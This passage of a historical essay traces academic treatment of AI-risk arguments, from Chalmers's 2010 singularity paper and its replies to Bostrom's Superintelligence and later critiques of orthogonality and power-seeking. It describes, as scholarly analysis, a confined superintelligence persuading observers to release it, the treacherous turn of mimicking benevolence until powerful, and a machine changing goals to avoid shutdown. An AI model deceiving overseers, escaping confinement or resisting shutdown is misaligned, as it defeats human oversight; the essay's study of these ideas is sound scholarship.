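A writer who uses an idea that grew on a mailing list should cite the version they are using and, separately, the earliest dated text they know of. If they cite a mailing-list message, they should give its author, list and date, and call it only the earliest *known* use. If someone claims an idea from memory, the writer should make that clear and give the date of the claim, not the date the person remembers. A citation of a wiki page should include the date of the version consulted, because its editors may have since credited someone else.

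An account of the paperclip maximiser's origin should cite Yudkowsky's post of 11 March 2003 as the earliest known mention and Bostrom's paper of that summer as the earliest known worked-out scenario. Anyone who uses the factory version should cite *Superintelligence*. Anyone who uses the paperclip maximiser to mean an AI with a goal that nobody chose should cite Yudkowsky's 2018 account, and note that he was describing something he remembered writing at least fifteen years earlier.

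## What did David Chalmers's 2010 paper and the replies to it add?

David Chalmers's case is a good test of whether academic philosophers mainly made other people's ideas respectable. He was one of the best-known philosophers of mind, having made his name with the "hard problem" of consciousness (why physical processes in a brain should produce any experience at all), and he held no post at the Singularity Institute. In 2010 he published a long article on the intelligence explosion in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which printed 26 replies two years later.

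### How he came to the subject

In *The Singularity*, his 2012 answer to those replies, Chalmers traced his interest to the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. At the time he felt he had thought of the intelligence explosion himself, but he later decided that others had probably influenced him, since he already knew Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), which discusses it. In 1996 he argued on Australian television that an intelligence explosion was possible, in a discussion with the AI researchers Rodney Brooks and Douglas Lenat. A year later he came across the word "singularity" on Eliezer Yudkowsky's website.

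The Singularity Institute then gave Chalmers a reason to write. In July 2009 McCabe (2009), in *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009*, told the SL4 mailing list that Chalmers would speak at the institute's annual conference in New York that October. Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, judged him the star speaker of the first day. According to Wood, Chalmers considered four ways to reach superintelligence. He thought that direct programming was really hard, that learning was still hard, and that copying the brain could not be extended beyond the human level. He favoured simulated evolution, in which programs compete in a virtual world and people keep the cleverest.

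Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) compared this to setting up the Matrix with only artificial inhabitants. The magazine's reporter noted that Chalmers wanted humans to merge with the machines eventually but had not considered in his talk whether the machines would want to merge with us. According to The New Atlantis (2009), the inventor Ray Kurzweil spent much of his talk disagreeing with Chalmers about how to bring about the singularity.

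Chalmers gave further talks at universities and at the West Point military academy before publishing *The Singularity* (2010), in which he regretted that academics had neglected the subject. Few people had appreciated I. J. Good's 1965 paper at the time, despite his eminence, and later discussion had taken place mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. Chalmers suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off. He listed exceptions, including papers by Bostrom and Hanson, two books by Moravec, symposia Hofstadter organised in 1999 and 2000, and the work of Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

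Chalmers claimed little originality, writing in a note that others had discussed his main themes many times, especially outside universities. He aimed to analyse these themes, perhaps strengthen their foundations, and bring them to the attention of philosophers and scientists. The Extropians had argued over Yudkowsky's example of computers that double their speed in ever shorter times. Chalmers traced the reasoning back to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, giving credit that others had missed. But when he quoted Good, he stopped just before the proviso about docility, as Yudkowsky and Omohundro had done.

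### The argument, premise by premise

Chalmers used three labels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs as follows, and Chalmers qualified every step with the words "absent defeaters":

1. AI will exist within centuries.
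2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. AI++ will therefore exist within a few centuries.

Many advocates of the singularity expected it within decades, so Chalmers considered these periods cautious. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers defined the word narrowly because the conclusion would be nearly empty if a defeater could be anything that might prevent superintelligence.

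Chalmers gave two arguments for expecting human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

Some philosophers deny that computation could reproduce human thought. Chalmers answered that his argument doesn't need the machine to be a conventional computer. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as the physicist Roger Penrose believed, engineers could build a machine that uses them too. John Searle had argued that a simulated brain might have no real understanding. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, because a system that acts superintelligently would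 transform the world whether or not it understands anything.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level AI. If engineers write, train or evolve it, they should soon be able to make a better one, because almost every computer program can be improved. But a better method of producing intelligence doesn't always produce more of it. Chalmers observed that better sex doesn't produce cleverer babies, and simulating a brain more accurately likewise gives a more accurate copy, not a more intelligent one. His best argument that AI is possible, which relied on brain simulation, therefore did not establish that AI+ would follow. He replied that simulated brains could run fast and in large groups, and would help people find a method that could be extended to produce more intelligent systems.

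The last step states Good's argument more exactly. Suppose each machine can build a successor δ times as intelligent as itself, where δ is greater than 1. After *n* generations the latest machine is δⁿ times as intelligent as the people who started the process. If δ is 1.1, a gain of 10 per cent each time, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But the gains might shrink. Chalmers gave the example of a 10 per cent gain that leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total increase would then never exceed about 21 per cent.

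Chalmers's argument rests on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. To support it, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. Their brains differ only slightly, but Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but Turing also had an unusual education and the right colleagues. It also gives little evidence about whether improvements get harder to find as designers get better.

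Chalmers then showed that the argument need not assume that intelligence is a single thing. It needs some ability G, such as programming, that helps its possessor create systems with more of G. G must also be correlated with some other ability that people care about. He summed up the requirements as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation". This answers the objection that intelligence is too vague a concept to support the argument, but it also reveals another way the argument could fail. Machines could become superb programmers without becoming much better at diplomacy or war, which a machine would also need to take over the world.

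Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines themselves, would choose not to continue. When he discussed the subject at West Point, the conversation turned to whether the American government might try to prevent AI because of the danger. The cadets and staff agreed that it would not, since a foreign power would then be more likely to develop it first.

### Values and the simulated world

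Chalmers expected disaster if a powerful machine had the wrong values, even if those values were not hostile. If a machine valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, he did not expect humans to survive in the long run. Yudkowsky and Omohundro had already made this point, and Chalmers cited both. He told readers that *Creating Friendly AI*, which the Singularity Institute had published on its own website, discussed most of the issues in this part of his journal article in much more depth.

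Chalmers sorted the possible remedies into internal constraints, on how a machine is built, and external constraints, on its relations with people. Among the internal constraints, he favoured starting from simulated or enhanced human brains, because their values would be imperfect in ways we understand. Engineers who wrote an AI directly could try to program its values, but they would have less control over a machine that had learned or evolved. Chalmers found evolution, the route he had bet on at the Summit, especially worrying, because creatures that succeed by reproducing are unlikely to defer to another species. He also suggested giving early machines a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next.

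All this assumes that a machine's values are independent of its intelligence. Chalmers attributed that view to Hume and contrasted it with Kant's view that some values are more rational than others. If Kant was right and intelligence correlates with rationality, a sufficiently intelligent machine might reject the values its makers gave it. This would make machines harder to control, but Chalmers thought an intelligence explosion might then bring "a morality explosion along with it".

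Chalmers listed ways in which the hope that a more intelligent AI would be more moral could fail. An AI might be intelligent without being rational, or Kant's kind of rationality might already include morality, so an intelligent AI could still lack it. He leaned towards Hume's view but was not certain. He also doubted the usual assumption in discussions of AI that every AI would keep its goals separate from its reasoning. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued over most of this on the Extropians' list in 1998 and 1999, but Chalmers identified it as a long-standing dispute that philosophers already knew how to discuss. He did this two years before Bostrom published his definition of the orthogonality thesis.

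The external constraint Chalmers considered most fully was the "leakproof singularity", in which people create AI inside a simulated world and watch it before giving it access to ours. He admitted that a perfect seal would be pointless, since we can learn from the machines only by observing them, and whatever we observe affects us. He argued, much as Vinge and Yudkowsky had, that a superintelligence that could talk to us would find a way to persuade us to release it. He added that information leaking in is as dangerous as a machine getting out. A machine that could read human texts could work out our psychology and, without ever speaking to us, behave in ways that would make an observer want to let it out. Even quirks in the design of its world might give it clues about its designers.

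This comes very close to the treacherous turn, four years before *Superintelligence*. But Chalmers applied the point only to machines far beyond human level. He thought people could still learn from watching earlier ones, provided the machines knew as little as possible about us. Bostrom argued that good behaviour should not reassure us even in these earlier machines. Developers have since trained their most capable systems on enormous amounts of human writing, so those systems do not meet Chalmers's condition.

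Chalmers concluded that attempts to confine a superintelligence would almost certainly fail, but that early AI would still be safer in a virtual world than in a robot body. He added that if the simulated beings were conscious, switching off their world would be a form of genocide, so he suggested slowing it down instead.

About a third of the article is on a different subject, whether a person could survive being copied into a computer. Chalmers thought the safest method would be to replace the brain one part at a time, so that consciousness was never interrupted.

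### The replies

Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recalled that he and Chalmers agreed on the symposium at a party at the end of a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where Chalmers had given a plenary talk on the singularity. Awret invited replies from many fields and received enough to fill two issues. He listed 24 articles by contributor. Chalmers answered those and two more, by the philosophers Selmer Bringsjord and Eric Steinhart.

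By Chalmers's count, the contributors included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, an economist, a neuroscientist, a physicist, a psychiatrist and one researcher from the Singularity Institute, Carl Shulman. He classed about four articles as fully endorsing the view that a singularity was likely, eleven as sympathetic, three as mildly sceptical and seven as thoroughly sceptical. Only three of those last seven discussed his premises in detail.

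Chalmers had hoped to interest philosophers in the intelligence explosion, but most of those who replied wrote about consciousness, personal identity or whether we live in a simulation, which were already philosophical subjects. Daniel Dennett, one of the most famous of them, treated the article as a disguised defence of Chalmers's views on consciousness. The three replies that dealt mainly with how to make an intelligence explosion go well came from the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Roman Yampolskiy and the economist Robin Hanson.

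Dennett also thought our dependence on the internet deserved more attention than the singularity. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, said the same of environmental catastrophe and nuclear war. Chalmers replied that if there was even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave millions free to think about the environment.

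McDermott objected that a series of improvements could go on forever and still approach a limit, if each was much smaller than the last. Chalmers answered that his definitions already ruled this out, because each machine had to exceed its maker by at least a fixed amount. That answers the formal objection, but McDermott could then ask why such machines should keep appearing. Chalmers agreed that this was the real issue and admitted that he had no conclusive argument. He added that even without cleverer designs, a machine that did the work of the Manhattan Project in a second would be close to superintelligent.

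Chalmers was disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought his whole case might depend on it. This may be a little unfair to the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, whom Awret credited with arguing that greater intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design. The most useful test came from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley, who parodied the argument. A superteacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, so there should be a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the human brain limits how good teachers can become. His reply helps the original argument only if designing AI is different in both respects.

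Shulman and Bostrom examined the claim that evolution shows that intelligence is achievable. Even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion, its inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced intelligence on their planet. We therefore can't infer much from our own existence about how hard intelligence is to produce. Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence free of this selection bias, such as signs of intelligence in octopuses, which evolved it separately from our ancestors. They concluded that human-level intelligence was not exceedingly improbable on a planet like ours.

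An article co-written by an Oxford philosopher and a Singularity Institute researcher persuaded Chalmers enough that he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on the argument from simulating the brain. This was the clearest change of mind in his reply. The article drew on the reasoning about one's own place in the world that Bostrom had studied for his doctorate.

Hanson thought people could deal with powerful machines through contracts and law, as older generations deal with younger ones, without having to give the machines human values. He suggested that the old could pay the young for a degree of loyalty. Chalmers doubted that humans would have enough to offer machines far more powerful than themselves, or that such machines would have much reason to obey human courts. He pointed to what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. He concluded that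 law might work, but only with machines whose values were already fairly close to ours, so people would still have to choose those values.

Yampolskiy connected Chalmers's leakproof singularity to the computer security problem of how to confine a program so that it cannot leak confidential information, which Butler Lampson had described in 1973. Chalmers had not cited this work in 2010, so while bringing the subject into academic discussion he had missed its existing academic history in computer science. Yampolskiy argued that nobody should ever release a confined superintelligence, even if it appeared benign. Chalmers disagreed, because somebody would probably build an unconfined one eventually, and it would be better if the first unconfined one was benign.

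Goertzel proposed building a slightly superhuman "AI Nanny" to watch for dangerous technology and stop anyone from building a more powerful AI until people understood the risks. Chalmers objected that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of equal intelligence, so by the time it was ready, somebody would probably have an ordinary AI one level more intelligent. Only a worldwide project with far more resources than its rivals could avoid this, and one rogue group could defeat it.

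Bringsjord made a less useful objection. He argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers could never create machines of a more powerful mathematical class, and so could never create superintelligence. Chalmers replied that a mouse and Einstein might both belong to the same class as ordinary computers, which would leave plenty of room for greater intelligence within it.

### Old ideas and new ones

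The table compares the main points of the 2010 article with earlier versions.

| Subject | Earlier version | What Chalmers contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Good, 1965 | separate premises, a list of defeaters and the proportionality thesis |
| Ever faster computers | Solomonoff, 1985; Yudkowsky, 1996 | a clear separation between gains in speed and gains in intelligence |
| Explosion in a single ability | programs that improve themselves, in Yudkowsky and Omohundro | a general argument that needs no measure of intelligence |
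| Machine values | Bostrom and Yudkowsky from 1998; Omohundro, 2007 | the comparison with Hume and Kant |
| Confinement | Vinge, 1993; Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments | the danger of information leaking in |

Most of the subjects Chalmers discussed were old, and much of his contribution was to clarify what a critic would have to deny. He stated the intelligence explosion argument more precisely than any of the earlier writers had, but he added much less to the arguments about what goals a machine would have.

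On LessWrong, a commenter on Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas wanted to include the film *The Terminator*, though he conceded that it had introduced no important new ideas. He wrote that its importance, like that of Chalmers's recent paper, was "in bringing old ideas to the attention of the broader public". Chalmers would have accepted much of this, since he had said in his notes that the themes were not new. But the commenter overlooked the paper's proportionality thesis and its version of the argument that does not rely on intelligence. He also named the wrong audience, because Chalmers was writing for philosophers and scientists. They had mostly ignored *The Terminator* and Kurzweil's 2005 bestseller, which had already reached the broader public.

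Philosophers did continue the discussion. Chalmers's article became part of several books:

- Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, reprinted the part on copying minds into computers, for a collection that the writer Damien Broderick co-edited.
- Susan Schneider included Chalmers's article in the second edition of *Science Fiction and Philosophy* (2016).
- Awret reprinted Chalmers's article the same year in a book based on the subject of the symposium.

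The academic publisher Springer published another collection, *Singularity Hypotheses*. Steinhart co-edited it, and it includes a chapter by a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012). All four books had an editor who had taken part in the symposium, so they are better evidence that the group stayed interested than that the interest spread beyond it.

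The Australian National University's record of Chalmers's article lists 427 citations. According to the abstract in that record, the article encouraged philosophers of mind to take transhumanism, uploading and the singularity more seriously. The abstract calls the article a "chapter", so it was probably written to introduce one of the reprints, and an editor introducing a reprint has good reason to call the article influential. The citation count is firmer evidence of attention, but it doesn't separate philosophers from computer scientists, or readers who cared about the danger from those who cared about uploading.

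## How did academic writing change the claims?

Chalmers wrote mostly about the intelligence explosion. People who argue about AI risk are usually concerned with a further claim, that an AI will probably destroy humanity unless its designers take special care to make it safe. Three versions of this claim appeared between 2010 and 2014, in a short paper by the Singularity Institute, a critical summary by Ben Goertzel, and the eighth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom qualified the claim most heavily, but the institute had already put it more cautiously in print than its supporters did when arguing for it.

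### The "Scary Idea"

In 2010 Goertzel blogged about OpenCog, his open-source project to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Commenters sympathetic to the Singularity Institute told him that building an AGI without proof of its safety amounted to killing everybody. He replied on 29 October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The institute had helped to fund OpenCog in 2008 and had given him the title of Director of Research, and he was still one of its advisers.

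Goertzel defined the "Scary Idea" as the belief that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He could not find a clear argument for it anywhere, so he put one together from what he had heard and read:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for the real ones.
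3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast (a "hard takeoff"), and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless its design was provably friendly, the resulting machine is highly likely to disregard people's right to exist.

Ben Goertzel stressed that his summary of the argument was not a quotation. He thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but found only the first premise reasonably plausible. He considered human values robust because they have changed over time and take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before a machine had plainly matched a highly intelligent human. His main complaint was that showing that something scary could happen is "a very different thing from having an argument that it's likely".

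Two of his premises also need repair. Engineers do not pick minds at random, so little follows from the first premise about the minds they would build. The second leaves out part of Yudkowsky's worry, which was that people would have trouble putting human values into a machine in the first place because they can't see by introspection how complicated those values are.

Even Goertzel changed his wording of the idea as he went along. He first wrote that anybody who succeeded in building advanced AGI would be highly likely to end the human race, and added the condition about design a few paragraphs later. Further on, he replaced "highly likely" with "almost sure".

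Goertzel recommended building simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, studying their behaviour and then deciding whether to go further. He doubted that anyone could prove a machine safe in advance, because a proof would depend on current physics, which scientists may revise, and because nobody knows how to turn the everyday notion of safety into a precise mathematical goal. He also said that anyone who believed the Scary Idea should stop building AGI and stop publishing on how to build it. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the institute, took up the disagreement with him in January 2012. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser began with views they shared, including that involuntary death is bad and that technology could prevent it.

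### What the institute had printed

In the institute's paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that they did not see it as their job to predict whether an intelligence explosion would "go well or poorly". They said that AIs *could* harvest all the available energy, and that human survival "would become unlikely" if the machines then found better uses for it than supporting human life. They admitted that improvements might get harder to find as AI advanced, and that nobody could be very confident of human-level AI in the next few decades. They thought the stakes were large enough to plan for it anyway. This is a form of expected-value reasoning, in which an uncertain danger deserves attention if the possible loss is great enough.

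They also included a premise missing from Goertzel's reconstruction. Citing Omohundro, they argued that many AIs could compete with humans for scarce resources without being hostile. The paper gives no month, so it may have come out after Goertzel complained that he had found no clear argument.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the earliest known full treatment of the treacherous turn, but he did not publish the first general argument for it. Four years earlier, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in a paper that unsafe AIs "might actively mimic safe benevolence until they became powerful", because being destroyed would stop them from working towards their goals. They concluded that many designs might look safe at first and still cause human extinction later. The passage is only two sentences long, but it includes the AI's cooperation and foresight, the misleading evidence and the final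 strike.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also wrote *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* together, for the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*. They rejected the question of whether AIs will be good or evil, because the term "AI" covers a vast range of possible designs. They wrote that the right reply was "Exactly which AI design are you talking about?" They suspected that people like the question because it would make a good premise for a film. They also emphasised that smarter minds could bring great benefits as well as risks.

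The institute's printed work was therefore already hedged, and the bold version came mainly from blog comments and conversation. Academic influence may still explain some of the caution, since three of the six works that the institute's paper recommends are by Bostrom.

### Bostrom's version

The eighth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is titled "Is the default outcome doom?" In it, Bostrom offers only the outline of a case for fearing existential catastrophe as "a plausible default outcome" if people create machine superintelligence. "Default" here means what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, so someone can accept the claim and still expect things to go well because people will probably make that effort. It is less clear whether "plausible" means that catastrophe is plausibly the default or only that it is one of several plausible defaults.

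Bostrom reasoned in three steps. The first superintelligence might well gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead to get its way over everyone else. The orthogonality thesis implies that it might not care about anything people value. The instrumental convergence thesis implies that it would probably still seek unlimited resources, and humans need those resources and are made of them. He admitted that this reasoning left some points unresolved, and spent much of the rest of the book on whether a project could prevent the machine from gaining such an advantage or choose its goals well.

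He phrased the second and third steps as warnings against complacency, writing that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share human values, or that one with a trivial goal will leave us alone. To refute either warning, an opponent has to show that the assumption is safe, which is much harder than showing that a disaster is unlikely. This shift in the burden of proof is one reason the chapter is easier to defend than the Scary Idea.

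The table compares the three versions.

| | Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | Goertzel's summary, 2010 | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | many designs "could cause human extinction" | "highly likely" end of the human race | "a plausible default outcome" is catastrophe |
| Condition | an intelligence explosion | no provably safe design | no special effort to prevent it |
| Why the goals would be bad | human values are complicated and hard to specify | random minds are seldom friendly | trivial goals are technically easier to build |
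| Why bad goals would kill people | competition for resources | not stated separately | instrumental convergence |
| Name of the remedy | Friendly AI | provably safe or Friendly AI | solving the control problem |

Bostrom's most useful change was to separate and name the theses. His readers can accept orthogonality, doubt the decisive advantage and see what follows, instead of having to judge the story as a whole, as they do with Goertzel's list. He also replaced the idea of choosing a mind at random with a claim about engineering, that it is easier to build a machine that calculates pi than one that values human welfare.

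"Control problem" is also a broader term than "Friendly AI". Bostrom divided control methods into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what a machine can do, for example by confining it or setting tripwires that detect trouble, while motivation selection shapes what it wants. The institute's term covers only motivation selection, since a machine locked in a box would be under control even if it were not friendly. Bostrom still wrote of "friendly and unfriendly AIs" in the book. The same year it came out, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) published *Why We Need Friendly AI*, an article for the Royal Institute of Philosophy.

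Bostrom also became more restrained about the benefits of superintelligence. In his 2003 paper on its ethics, he imagined it helping people enlarge their minds and live lives of joyful play. In his 2014 preface, he hoped for an outcome that would be "survivable and beneficial". He also dropped the word "singularity", complaining of its "techno-utopian connotations". The institute's 2010 paper was nearly as restrained, promising cures for disease, less nuclear danger and more meaningful lives, so Bostrom had toned down his own earlier writing more than the institute's.

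### A book that is "probably wrong"

Bostrom warned in his preface that many of the book's points were probably wrong, and that he might have missed something important enough to overturn his conclusions. He made fun of the "unsightly smudge" of words such as "possibly" and "may well" in the text, but said he had placed each one deliberately. He also said the book did not depend on a breakthrough being near. He thought superintelligence was somewhat likely to arrive this century, but admitted that nobody knew.

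Bostrom conceded errors but gave no ground to the people who disagreed with him. He added that the other published views were "substantially worse", including the view that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now. In one passage he dropped the qualifiers, writing that once an unfriendly superintelligence exists, it would prevent us from replacing it, and "Our fate would be sealed."

Qualifiers tell readers how sure the writer is, but they don't replace evidence. Wilson (2017), reviewing Bostrom's book in a journal he edited, complained that Bostrom drew consequences from assumptions with little evidence. Adding "may" to such an assumption makes the sentence more accurate but tells the reader nothing more about the risk.

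Whether that matters depends on what the sentence is used to justify. If there were a 1 per cent chance that AI would kill the eight billion people now alive, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, and reducing it would be worth the work of a few hundred researchers. Bostrom does not need a high probability to justify such research, but he would need a much higher one to justify stopping AI development, because delay can also do harm. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), Petersen pointed out that excessive caution could postpone a machine that might end famine and cancer, and that donors were already moving money to AI safety that would otherwise have saved people from starvation. Goertzel had made the first point in 2010 with the slogan that avoiding beneficial AGI was "killing my grandma".

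### Does the conclusion still follow?

The argument has four steps: superintelligence arrives, the first one gains a decisive advantage, its goals leave out human welfare, and it pursues them in a way that kills people. If each step has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has about a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴). If each has a 50 per cent chance, the sequence has about a 6 per cent chance. To make the outcome 90 per cent likely, each step would need a chance of more than 97 per cent.

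Bostrom's qualifiers are much weaker than that. In his summary, the first superintelligence "may" shape the future, "could easily" have inhuman goals and "would likely" have reason to seek resources without limit. These words support his cautious conclusion that humanity could easily become extinct, but not Goertzel's "highly likely". The multiplication can also underestimate the danger, because it covers only the disaster Bostrom feared from a single AI, and several AIs together might cause the same disaster.

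The step about decisive advantage attracted the earliest objections. Bostrom wrote that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort spent on improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Suppose the machine does the work of improving itself, so that the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if the difficulty stays the same, but only by a fixed amount each year if the difficulty rises in proportion too. The speed of the takeoff therefore depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, which critics had already identified as the weak step in Good's argument.

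Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015) collected three doubts about this. Robin Hanson thought of intelligence as many separate mental skills, with no single place where one project could improve them all and pull ahead of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has since become one of the best-known scientists warning about AI, suspected that growing complexity might limit intelligence, which could also explain why whales are not cleverer than people despite their larger brains. Brundage judged that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "hardly settles the issue".

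#### Two senses of intelligence

Vincent Müller, who had organised conferences on AI for Bostrom's institute, and Michael Cannon made a more philosophical objection in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021). They argued that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will surpass us and escape our control concerns general intelligence, the broad ability that humans have. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving given goals. If the premises use different senses, the conclusion does not follow. If both are about general intelligence, Müller and Cannon thought the orthogonality thesis false, because a generally intelligent being can also think about whether its goals are worth having. If both are about instrumental intelligence, they saw no reason to expect a superintelligence that humans could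 not control. They accepted that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could still do great damage.

The mathematician Olle Häggström defended the standard argument against them the same year. He had already given one answer in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020), which imagined a machine considering a switch from making paperclips to making thumbtacks. As Bostrom's question to Brown had implied in 1999, the machine could judge the change only by its existing goal, so it would probably stay with paperclips. A machine can therefore reflect on its goals without improving them by human standards.

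Müller and Cannon could reply that a truly general intelligence could question the standard too. This is close to Kant's view, and it returns the dispute to where Bostrom and Yudkowsky left it in 1999. But their objection also raises a practical question that Bostrom's narrow definition leaves open, whether skill at prediction and planning is enough to take over the world. It may well be, since armies and companies have done a great deal of harm with little reflection on their goals. Still, the narrow definition that made the orthogonality thesis easier to defend also made it harder to assume that intelligence is enough for a takeover.

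#### Can a machine's goals stay fixed?

Petersen doubted that goals and intelligence can stay separate in a machine with complicated aims. Even for "maximise paperclips", a programmer would have to say whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether anything counts once there is no paper left to clip. Nobody could write down all the details, so the machine would have to learn them, just as Bostrom agreed that it would have to learn human values.

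But learning a final goal is puzzling. If the machine corrects its goal by some deeper standard, that standard was already its real goal. If it has no deeper standard, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen borrowed a solution from philosophers who hold that we reason about our final goals partly by making vague ones more specific. He suggested that the standard is coherence, or how well all the machine's beliefs and aims fit together. Coherence is too formal to be a goal, but a machine that uses it would be reasoning about its final goals, and he thought ethics could enter through that reasoning.

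Petersen supported this with the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays. Street's character, Hortense, books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified that day and cancel, so she has to arrange to be forced into it, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Bostrom had allowed that such a person could be a superb planner. Petersen replied that Bostrom also holds that intelligent agents protect their final goals from change, while Hortense's goals change twice a week.

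Petersen concluded only that an ethical superintelligence is more probable than Bostrom allows. He admitted that coherence may not be enough, because a perfectly consistent tyrant could want as much suffering as possible. His argument also applies only to goals that need interpretation, and "Calculate the decimals of pi", the example Bostrom used in his chapter on doom, needs hardly any. Even if a machine does have to work out for itself what a paperclip is, it has no obvious reason to choose the definition that suits us.

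Miller and colleagues found a different reason for a machine to change its goals. Suppose a paperclip machine would make 1,000 paperclips if its operators left it running, but they are so worried that it has only a 30 per cent chance of surviving. Its expected output is 300. If it rewrote itself to care as much about its operators as about paperclips, it might make only 500, but with a 90 per cent chance of survival its expected output would be 450, so it should change by its original standard. The change must be real if the operators can inspect its goals and would notice a false one.

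Bostrom had listed this kind of exception himself, and Miller and colleagues examined how it affects the thesis. They took "more or less" to mean that we should typically expect orthogonality, and they distinguished two versions. On the strong version, nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. On the weak version, nearly every such pair can go together in at least one environment. Machines that have to bargain with powerful rivals are counterexamples to the strong version, since their intelligence affects which goals they end up with.

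They nevertheless stated that nothing in their analysis weakened the case for AI risk. This is true of a machine that already dominates its surroundings, as in Bostrom's scenario, because it has nobody to reassure. Their argument does offer some hope for the period before a machine becomes dominant. A weak machine that people can inspect might have reason to become friendly for good, whereas one that can hide its goals would do better to pretend and then take a treacherous turn. In their own story, the machine really changes only because it expects to be caught if it cheats.

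#### How much do goals converge?

J. Dmitri Gallow tested the convergence thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by asking what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its desires, and choices that give it more options later. He did not find a general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as resources or better technology, and concluded that his results supported Bostrom's fears weakly at best.

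A small example shows why an agent might tend to keep its options open. Suppose it can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose later among three others. If each of the four is equally likely to be its favourite, it will prefer to stay on three times out of four. This bias is real but well short of certainty, and it depends on how you count the outcomes. Engineers also don't choose an AI's desires at random, and training might make those desires much more or much less dangerous than random ones.

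David Thorstad, in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), criticised mathematical results of the kind that Benson-Tilsen and Soares had proved. One difficulty is that although power may be useful for most goals, it does not follow that AIs will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. A person who wants savings for her bakery does not usually try to own the economy. Bostrom had an answer for the case of a machine that has no rivals and can expand using very few resources, but his general thesis does not show that AIs would pursue power that far in other cases.

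In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney found some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But he thought the claim might predict little, because an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. He thought it predicted more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

Bostrom had reached much the same limit informally, by making exceptions for agents that compete with equals or cannot expand easily. Here his exceptions made the thesis more accurate, since they covered the cases where later critics found it weakest. They also made the conclusion depend more on the decisive advantage, which is his least secure premise and not one of the three famous arguments.

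### What became of the qualifiers

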